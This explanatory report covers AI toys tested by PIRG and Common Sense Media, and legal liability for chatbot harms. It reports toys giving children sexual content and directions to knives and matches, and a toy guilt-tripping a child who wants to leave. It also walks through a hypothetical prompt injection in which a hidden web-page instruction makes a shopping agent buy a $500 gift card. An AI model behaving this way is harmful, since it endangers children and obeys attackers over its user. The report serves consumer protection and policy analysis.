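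If 100 of an app's 1,000 users are minors, and its age estimate is right 90 percent of the time for both minors and adults, the app would restrict 90 minors and miss 10. It would also restrict 90 of the 900 adults, so half the restricted users would be adults. These adults could appeal by showing a document that proves their age, but they would give up the privacy that age estimation was supposed to protect.

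This tension also appears in lawsuits that eight American states filed against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent and of doing too little to identify which users are children. OpenAI could address both complaints by checking age once and then deleting the data, but continuously monitoring how people write would make the complaint about data collection harder to answer.

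Better age checks might not have changed much for Adam. If the complaint is right, ChatGPT had already stored his age, 16, and the app failed to respond to it appropriately. An age check is useful only if it changes how the app behaves, such as by setting stricter limits on what the model will discuss or alerting someone who can help.

Companies that run companion apps can go further and stop minors from having open-ended conversations with artificial characters. Teenagers then can't spend months talking to a character, and the company doesn't have to rely on a model behaving well after hundreds of messages. But the restriction works only as well as the age check, and teenagers it keeps out can turn to a general assistant like the one Adam used.

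Some users would also lose a chatbot they have come to depend on. They may take a sudden refusal or a closed account as a rejection, possibly when they most need help. This is a good reason to end such conversations carefully and offer a person to talk to instead. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was exploring a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach through ChatGPT, but warned that it would take time to get right. Such a service could give someone in crisis more than another hotline number, provided a professional was available when they needed one.

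## Tests of children's toys that contain chatbots

OpenAI doesn't allow children under 13 to use its models, but other companies sell toys that appear to run on them, including some for children as young as three. The US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, has published a toy safety report every year for four decades, and its November 2025 report was the first to include AI toys. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes how these toys responded when PIRG's researchers asked them about knives, drugs and sex.

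### From scripted dolls to language models

Mattel's Hello Barbie, released in 2015, sent a recording of the child's voice to a server, where software picked a reply from thousands of lines that writers had prepared. Somebody could read every line before the doll went on sale. A toy with a language model generates a new reply each time, so the maker has to rely on instructions and filters to keep the replies suitable.

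PIRG bought four toys, but one, Robot MINI, couldn't hold an internet connection long enough for a full test. The other three were Kumma, a teddy bear from the Chinese company FoloToy; Miko 3, a small robot with a screen; and Grok, a stuffed rocket from the company Curio. The toy Grok is unrelated to xAI's chatbot of the same name. The researchers set the user's age to five on Miko 3 and Grok, but Kumma had no age setting.

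| Toy | Maker's age range | Model | Dangerous objects it helped to find | Mature topics in long conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curio's Grok | 3–12 | Unclear, but OpenAI and Perplexity may receive the child's data | Plastic bags | Kept to its limits |
| Miko 3 | 5–10 | Unclear | Plastic bags, matches | Remembered too little for a long conversation |
| Kumma | None given | OpenAI's GPT-4o by default | Knives, pills, matches, plastic bags | Discussed sex explicitly |

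### Ordinary questions and persistent probing

Some of the unsafe answers came after a single question that a four-year-old could easily ask. When a researcher asked Kumma where to find knives in the house, it suggested a kitchen drawer or a knife block, and added that an adult should help. Kumma's owner can switch it to other models. When it used one from the French company Mistral, it explained step by step how to light a match, while warning that matches were for grown-ups.

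The researchers had to work harder to get sexual answers. Early in a conversation, all three toys tended to avoid mature topics or refer the user to an adult, though Kumma often gave some information first. The researchers then held conversations of ten minutes to an hour, because a chatbot's safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer. One conversation began with the cartoon character Peppa Pig and innocent ideas for a date. When the researcher mentioned "kink", Kumma explained the term, listed several kinds and asked which sounded like the most fun. In another conversation, a researcher asked about sex more persistently, and Kumma introduced role-play scenarios that the researcher hadn't mentioned.

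PIRG accepts that a child is unlikely to ask such questions the way the researchers did. The answers about knives and matches should worry the parents of a small child more, because the researchers got them without probing. The sexual answers are a more realistic risk for an older child who has heard a word at school. But one word was enough to start Kumma on the subject, and it then introduced new ideas, so a child wouldn't need to know as much as the researchers.

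Long conversations with the other toys didn't end this way. Curio's rocket readily talked about Norse warriors dying gloriously in battle, but wouldn't let the researcher's own warrior have a weapon. Miko 3 usually forgot each question before the next, which made it a duller companion but also made its conversations unlikely to drift.

Miko 3 had a different problem in ordinary use. It sometimes objected when researchers said they were leaving, and once said it "would feel very sad". When one researcher said, "I want to play with my friends," it started a music video. PIRG couldn't tell whether the company had intended these responses.

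Murray and colleagues describe the answers they published as a sample, because the toys sometimes gave different answers to the same question. Their tests show what these toys can say to a child, but not how often they say it.

### Who writes the toy's rules

OpenAI told PIRG that its policies require businesses that use its models to "keep minors safe" and not expose them to sexual or violent content. OpenAI also monitors its services for violations and offers tools for detecting harmful material, but PIRG couldn't establish whether toy makers had to use those tools.

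The toy maker writes the instructions that make a general model play a character such as a bear or a rocket, and decides which filters to add. Parents generally see neither. Curio gave parents full transcripts, which could reveal a bad answer after the child had heard it. FoloToy gave them no information about Kumma's conversations. Miko's app showed 19 minutes of use in a week when the researchers had used the robot for more than an hour, and its paid time limit applied only to the children's section of the phone app.

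This division of duties works badly if the model company doesn't know that a customer makes toys. Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* describes how PIRG tested this for a March 2026 report by signing up as a developer with five companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the product was for and whether minors would use it. PIRG then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, taking less than 15 minutes for each.

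Google forbids developers from using its AI in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys whose sellers said they used Gemini. PIRG also found more than 20 that ran on OpenAI's models, according to da Costa's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. Some sellers may be naming a famous model that their toy doesn't contain, which would also make it harder for parents to choose.

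R.J. Cross, who leads PIRG's research on AI toys, argues that a company with no child-safe chatbot of its own shouldn't let "anyone with a credit card" make one from its technology. OpenAI replied that its rules apply to every developer and that it runs classifiers to help prevent harm to minors. There is a case for leaving some filtering to the toy maker, which knows how old its customers are. The model company may not know, and there is no reason for a classifier to flag a question about where the matches are if the user is presumed to be an adult.

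### What happened to Kumma

OpenAI suspended FoloToy the day after PIRG published its findings, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, an Ars Technica story. FoloToy stopped selling all its AI toys, not only its Kumma bear, according to *Toys with AI inside* (2025), a 25 November message from the U.S. PIRG Education Fund to its supporters. By 12 December Kumma was back on sale. PIRG tested it again and found that it no longer explained kinks or how to light a match.

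It isn't clear which model Kumma was using by then. In March 2026 FoloToy was still advertising access to OpenAI's GPT-5.1, but OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access remained revoked. Landymore suggests that FoloToy may have made a false claim, opened an account under another name, or used one of the models that OpenAI lets anyone download. Suspension would be a weak punishment if a banned company could return under a new name.

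The improvement in FoloToy's bear, Kumma, has lasted. PIRG tested seven toys for its 2026 report, and Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even when they were long, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). FoloToy had fixed the worst failures within a month of the first report, so it could presumably have fixed them before selling the bear.

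Alilo, another toy maker, received the same warning but did less in response. Its Smart AI Bunny, for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers in both years' tests. The company promised a "rigorous and detailed review" in December 2025, but in 2026 the bunny also told researchers where to look for bleach, batteries and knives. The GoLabs AI Panda also gave sexually explicit answers, and it provided a ten-point list of places to find knives. Both toys' filters became less reliable as conversations went on. *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* (Carley, 2026) reports that a toy yeti called Ebloma ILY gave directions to batteries and plastic bags.

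### How often a toy gives a bad answer

For its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), the American non-profit Common Sense Media tested Miko 3, Bondu and Curio's Grem with accounts set to ages 6 to 13, using both prepared questions and free play. It rated 27 percent of the toys' replies unsuitable for children, including risky advice, unsafe role-play and content about drugs or self-harm. In its survey, 4 percent of parents whose children used AI toys reported that the toy had said something inappropriate. Common Sense Media concludes that the real rate is much higher than parents report.

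The two figures measure different things, because one is a share of replies and the other a share of families. Suppose 27 percent of replies in everyday play were unsuitable, and each reply was independent of the others. The chance that a child would hear at least one in only ten replies would be:

1 − 0.73^10 ≈ 0.96, or about 96 percent

Almost every child with such a toy would then have heard one on the first day. A third of the parents surveyed weren't sure what the toy had said, but parents are unlikely to have missed that much. The testers' questions about sensitive subjects probably explain a good part of the gap. A better estimate would need a random sample of real conversations, which the toy companies have and outside researchers mostly don't.

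Researchers at the University of Cambridge recorded children aged three to five as they talked to Gabbo, a toy made by Curio. Aniefuna's *AI Toys Are Entering Early Childhood* describes a three-year-old who told Gabbo he was sad. Gabbo told him not to worry and to "keep the fun going". When a five-year-old kissed the toy and said she loved it, it reminded her to "ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided".

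Nobody was trying to provoke these replies. Neither was dangerous, but the second looks like a standard safety message triggered by a child's affection. TechRadar's *AI teddy bears spark fresh 'Funzo' fears* mentions a malfunctioning toy that told children "I can't help with killing you", which also reads like a refusal. Stricter filters could produce more replies like these unless the makers also rewrite the refusals for small children.

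In December 2025, NBC News reported in *AI kids' toys talk about sex* that toys had repeated Chinese Communist Party talking points during tests.

### Microphones in the playroom

A toy that holds conversations has to record them. Kumma listened only while the user pressed its paw, and Miko 3 waited to hear its name. Curio's rocket listened whenever it was on, and it joined in several times when the researchers were talking to each other. In the 2026 tests, a robotic pet called Ropet Kamomo unexpectedly photographed a researcher, even in a mode that was supposed to prevent new photographs.

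The recordings and transcripts may then pass through several companies, any of which could leak them. Curio names four companies that may hold a child's personal information. It says it deletes audio promptly and keeps transcripts for 90 days. Miko's policy allows it to store biometric data, such as face scans, for up to three years. Murray and colleagues found no privacy terms for Kumma, and setting it up required an unsecured wireless connection. American law requires a parent's consent before a company collects a child's data, but FoloToy never asked for it.

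A leak of a toy's recordings could expose things a child would not tell a stranger. Criminals could also use the recordings to convince parents that their child is in danger, since they can clone a voice from about three seconds of audio.

### The makers' case

Toy companies market these products as educational, and some also promote them as an alternative to screens. Critics accept some of these claims. Murray and colleagues cite a study in which talking to a chatbot improved primary school pupils' results in English as a foreign language. Common Sense Media found that the toys could encourage curiosity and make up stories around a child's interests. In a survey of 1,004 parents of children up to age eight, 49 percent had bought an AI toy or were considering it, according to CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026).

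However, the classroom study didn't test a toy, and researchers in the field want systems built for particular lessons, not general chatbots. Common Sense Media found no evidence that AI toys teach better than ordinary toys or parents, and it found that the AI toys gave wrong answers about science and history. The marketing also doesn't match what parents want. Only 22 percent of parents want an AI toy to be a companion, but Miko's website said Miko 3 was "built to be your new best friend".

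Curio told CapRadio that it supports independent evaluation and clearer industry standards on parental controls, data collection and emotional safeguards. Its rocket's performance in PIRG's conversation tests is probably the best evidence that a toy maker can handle conversations with children reasonably well. Mattel has been more cautious. It announced a partnership with OpenAI in 2025 but delayed its plans for an AI toy, The National (2025) reported.

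### Bans and the pressure on shops

Common Sense Media advises against AI toys for children aged five and under, and urges caution up to age 12. On 23 November 2026, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests show that they are safe. They had found more than 50 such toys on Amazon's American site. Amazon replied that it requires sellers to comply with the law, and eBay that it continually reviews its policies, but neither reply included a promise to stop sales. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had withdrawn two of the toys PIRG tested, according to Toy News Online's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026).

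On 10 September 2026 California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 867* (GovBuddy, 2026), which bans the manufacture and sale of toys that contain a "companion chatbot" for four years from 1 January 2027. The ban covers toys for children under 16, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*. An analysis by the California Assembly lists the state's paediatricians among the supporters and its retailers' association among the opponents. New York legislators have also considered limits. Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026) reports that consumer advocates are urging other states to ban the toys.

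A temporary ban gives researchers time to study the effects on children, but it also removes the better toys along with the worst. Sellers may try to evade it. Many of the Amazon listings promoted toys for three-year-olds while showing an age setting of 16 to 18, so regulators will have to check more than the stated age.

The definition of a companion chatbot may leave another gap. According to CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026), the term means a system that gives human-like replies and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. A toy maker could argue that a toy with almost no memory doesn't qualify. Such a toy might be less likely to drift into talk about sex, but Miko 3 forgot nearly everything and still told a user whose age was set to five where to find matches.

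## Who is legally responsible when a manipulated app harms someone

A ban like California's can keep a toy out of shops, but it doesn't compensate people an app has already harmed. Compensation depends mostly on older kinds of law. Product liability covers injuries from defective goods, consumer protection law applies to companies that mislead customers or treat them unfairly, and payment law determines who bears the loss when a purchase goes wrong. Most of these rules predate chatbots, and courts have only begun to apply them to AI apps.

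### Is the app a defective product?

In most American states, a strict product liability claim has four main elements: the defendant sold a product, the product was defective, the defect caused an injury, and the product was being used in a foreseeable way at the time. The victim doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. A negligence claim requires that proof, but it doesn't depend on whether the company sold a product.

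Chatbot lawsuits mostly concern design defects. California courts may find a design defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Adam Raine's parents argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, a March 2026 University of Minnesota article.

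#### Software as a product

Courts have traditionally applied product liability to goods, not to services, ideas or information. Someone injured by a badly made ladder can sue its maker, but a reader injured by following bad advice in a book usually can't bring a product liability claim against the publisher. A chatbot resembles both, because a company designs and sells it but most of what it delivers is text.

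The best-known American ruling came on 21 May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the case of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after using the companion app Character.AI. The company argued that software isn't a tangible good, but the federal court in Florida rejected this argument and let the claim go ahead, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of an age check, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed.

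Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling settled. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a practitioner guide, says it confirms that courts are examining how each chatbot feature works, as they did with social media. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), written from the defence side, considers the question still open. The cautious reading seems better because the judge was deciding only whether the case could continue, she refused the defendants an early appeal, and the parties settled before anyone tested the evidence.

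The National Law Review reports that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in the California cases, and predicts that this label will decide the outcome if a court accepts it. Accepting it would end the product liability claims, but families could still win on negligence. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, even though the court had declined to treat those features as products. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues that California should extend product liability to such features.

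#### When someone else misused it

A company can defend itself by arguing that the victim or a third party misused its product. American courts generally accept this defense only if the misuse was unforeseeable, though a victim's own fault can reduce the damages.

OpenAI is using a version of this defence in Florida, where victims of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University are suing it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI argued it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. A month later, OpenAI added that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

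The defence looks weaker for prompt injection. The attacker is a criminal stranger, but a company that has publicly said the problem is unlikely ever to be fully solved can hardly call an attack unforeseeable. It is harder to decide whether an agent is defective when no company knows how to stop every attack. A victim would probably point to a safer existing design, such as Anthropic's "auto mode", which stopped nearly all the attacks in the company's browser test. If a rival sold an agent with no comparable protection, a jury might well find the rival's design defective.

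#### The EU's new directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive directly addresses liability for software. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product, and its preamble mentions AI systems and cloud software. The victim must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. But a court can order the company to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely.

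Under the directive, a company also can't reduce its liability by showing that a third party's act contributed to the damage, although its liability can be reduced if the victim was at fault. An attacker's planted instruction would therefore not excuse a company whose agent was defective.

However, the directive covers only certain kinds of damage, including death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that the victim didn't use for work. If a planted instruction made an agent delete someone's family photographs, the owner could have a claim, but probably not if it made the agent send them to a stranger, because the directive doesn't cover a loss of privacy on its own. It doesn't cover purely financial loss either.

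Bad advice is another doubtful case, because the preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old directive that a newspaper wasn't a defective product even though it printed mistaken advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A company could compare a chatbot's answer to that article. A victim could reply that the newspaper only printed someone's advice, whereas the chatbot's software generated it.

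### Did the company mislead or fail to protect consumers?

Consumer protection law doesn't depend on whether an app is a product, and regulators can act before anyone proves an injury. These are the main rules:

| Law | Main requirement | Applies from | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | No unfair or deceptive practices | Already in force | Federal Trade Commission |
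| California's SB 243 | Companion chatbots need a crisis protocol and extra protections for minors | 1 January 2026 | Anyone injured by a violation |
| New York's companion law | Companion chatbots need a crisis protocol and must remind users that they aren't human | 5 November 2025 | State attorney general |
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | No AI systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people | 2 February 2025 | National authorities |

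#### The FTC's demands

On 14 October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena, in an inquiry it had begun that summer. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that on 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received such demands, without naming them.

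Under the FTC Act, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and its benefits don't outweigh that injury. Advertising an agent as safe while knowing how easily strangers could hijack it might be deceptive. Hidden text could help show that a practice is unfair, because users can't reasonably avoid instructions they can't see.

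The law might apply that way, but the FTC hasn't accused either company of breaking it. Its demands are a way of gathering evidence. The inquiry followed incidents in which unreleased models broke into outside systems during tests, so it may have little to do with hijacked consumer apps. Anthropic has warned investors that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to its models.

An earlier FTC inquiry is more directly about the harms companion apps can cause. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they limit harm to children, enforce age restrictions and use personal information from conversations. The agency can issue such orders to study an industry without suspecting anyone of an offence.

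States also have consumer protection laws, and the eight that sued OpenAI in October rely on them. The states accuse the company of misleading people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will continue to improve them. The complaints come from the same outside lawyers and, as Bernard and Hendrix found, share large identical passages, so the number of states is weaker evidence than it seems.

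#### Companion-chatbot laws

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires the operator of a companion chatbot to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm that includes referring users at risk to a crisis service. The operator must also disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it is human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them to take a break at least every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. From 1 July 2027, the operator must also report to the state each year.

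General assistants may also fall under the law, because one with memory can arguably sustain the kind of relationship that defines a companion chatbot. But the law requires a protocol without guaranteeing that it will work. ChatGPT repeatedly showed crisis messages to Adam Raine, so a company could follow much of this law and still fail someone in a similar position.

People injured by a violation of California's SB 243 can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *California SB 243*. It isn't obvious what counts as one violation. If an app failed to show a teenager 50 break reminders, the minimum could be $1,000 if the faulty feature counts as one violation, or $50,000 if each missed reminder counts separately.

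New York's law came first and also requires a crisis protocol, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that California's law was the first to include protections designed for minors.

#### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act prohibits systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Companies have had to comply with both since 2 February 2025, and fines became possible that August.

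These bans are a much better fit for a companion app designed to keep lonely users paying than for a hijacked assistant, where a stranger does the manipulating. They also set a high threshold. The toy robot Miko 3 said it would feel sad if a researcher left. That reply may well exploit a small child's trust, but a regulator would also have to show significant harm, and a few extra minutes with a toy probably isn't enough.

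### Who pays when a hijacked agent buys something?

Suppose a man asks his agent to buy printer ink for no more than $40, using a payment card saved in his shopping account. One page the agent reads contains a hidden instruction to buy a $500 gift card and send the code to a stranger. The agent obeys, and the man is never asked to approve the purchase.

Product liability is unlikely to help him, because American courts, like the EU directive, generally exclude purely financial loss from such claims. He could try a contract or consumer protection claim against the agent's maker, but the terms of service may limit its liability, and few people would hire a lawyer over $500. His best hope is the bank, which normally has to refund a payment he didn't authorise.

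#### American rules

For a debit card, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act treats a payment as unauthorised if someone other than the account holder initiates it without actual authority and the account holder gets no benefit. There is an exception if he gave that other person his card or login. Congress passed the law in 1978 with human beings in mind, and there are at least three ways to apply it to an agent:

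- The agent is the man's tool, like a browser. He initiated the payment himself and loses $500.
- The attacker took control of the tool. The attacker initiated the payment, so the man should get all his money back if he reports it within 60 days of the bank sending his statement.
- The agent is like a friend to whom he lent his card. The exception applies and he loses $500, even though the friend broke his instructions.

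A recent decision makes the comparison with a friend less likely. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that under the federal hacking law a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing". Techdirt's *Negligence stories* points out that the difficult part is working out which person. The ruling doesn't bind courts that interpret payment law, and even if they followed it, they would still have to choose between the man and the attacker.

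If the man paid by credit card, he is liable for at most $50 of unauthorised charges. But the bank can argue that the agent had "apparent" authority, because the shop saw a normal purchase from his own account. He may be able to dispute the charge on other grounds, such as non-delivery, but that wouldn't help much here because the shop delivered the gift card as ordered.

#### EU and UK rules

Under EU and British law, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. The man consented to a purchase of up to $40, so he has a good argument that he never consented to one of $500. His argument would be much weaker if he had told the agent to buy whatever it thought he needed. The bank has to prove that he authorised the payment, and a record showing that his card was used isn't necessarily enough.

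If the payment was unauthorised, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. If a card was lost or stolen, the bank may sometimes deduct up to €50 in the EU or £35 in the UK. It can refuse the refund if the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A bank might call it grossly negligent to let an agent shop unsupervised, which seems harsh if the agent's maker advertised it for that purpose.

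European banks must ask customers to confirm many online payments, often in a banking app that displays the amount and the payee. If a customer sees "$500" and approves it, the bank will probably treat the payment as authorised, even if an AI agent misled them about the reason for it. If the bank skipped a required check, the customer generally owes nothing unless they acted fraudulently.

Since October 2024, an extra UK rule has required banks to reimburse most people whom a fraudster tricks into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000, though banks may deduct up to £100. The rule doesn't cover card payments. It is also designed for cases where the fraudster deceives the customer, and here the fraudster deceived only the agent. A customer whose agent was deceived might therefore have a weaker claim than one who was deceived directly, which regulators probably didn't intend.

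The table shows what the man would lose.

| Payment | If unauthorised | If authorised | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US debit card | Nothing, if he reports it in time | $500 | Whether he or the attacker initiated it |
| US credit card | At most $50 | $500, unless he wins a dispute with the shop | Whether the agent had apparent authority |
| EU or UK card | Usually nothing | The full amount | Whether consent to the task covers the payment |
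| UK bank transfer | Usually nothing | At most £100 if the scam rule applies, otherwise the full amount | Whether deceiving the agent counts as deceiving him |

If the bank refunds the user, it may recover the money from the shop, which sold a real gift card and did nothing wrong, while the company that made the agent pays nothing. No court appears to have ruled on any of this, probably because researchers have yet to confirm a case in which a criminal's planted instruction cost a user money.

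### What else courts haven't decided

The largest open question in the American cases may be whether the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers a chatbot's output. If it does, most injury claims would probably fail, according to the American Enterprise Institute article *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, which favors that protection. The judge in *Garcia* said only that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech.

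Another American law, Section 230, protects online services from liability for information that other people provide. It matters most for fake customer service numbers. Google could argue that a scammer supplied the number and its AI only repeated it, while a victim could reply that Google's own system wrote the sentence calling the number official. Google's argument is harder to make when the AI invents the falsehood. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a judge ordered Google to defend a suit over false AI statements about the activist Robby Starbuck.

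Under the new European directive, a substantially modified product can count as a new one. Companies update their models every few months, so courts will have to decide which updates are large enough to bring an assistant launched before 9 December 2026 under the directive.

### Should companies pay even if they were careful?

Some legislators want to settle liability before the courts do. A New Jersey bill would classify chatbots as products and make their providers strictly liable, according to EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that in September 2026 senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models.

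One argument for strict liability is that injured users wouldn't have to prove carelessness, which is hard when they can't inspect the model and only the company holds the necessary internal records. Strict liability would also give companies a financial reason to add safeguards that already exist, or to hold back a feature until it is safer. Companies can spread the cost of rare accidents over millions of customers, while a victim would have to bear the whole loss.

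Opponents of strict liability, which applies even when a company took care, argue that no known design stops every attack, so companies might withdraw useful agents or make chatbots refuse to discuss anything painful. A large company could pay the claims more easily than a small competitor. Suicide also has many causes, and strict liability does not help establish whether a chatbot caused a death.

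Strict liability would change less than both sides tend to claim. The victim still has to prove a defect, so a company doesn't have to pay for every injury. When a court weighs a design's risks against its benefits, it considers much the same questions as in a negligence case.

Strict liability seems to suit payments better than conversations. An unwanted $500 purchase is easy to identify, and the loss is easy to measure. The agent's maker can prevent many such purchases by setting a spending limit or asking for approval, with little inconvenience to other users. In a conversation about suicide, the cause of harm is much harder to identify, and excessive caution could hurt other people who need to talk. Under negligence law, a court can at least consider whether the company's safeguards were reasonable given what it knew.
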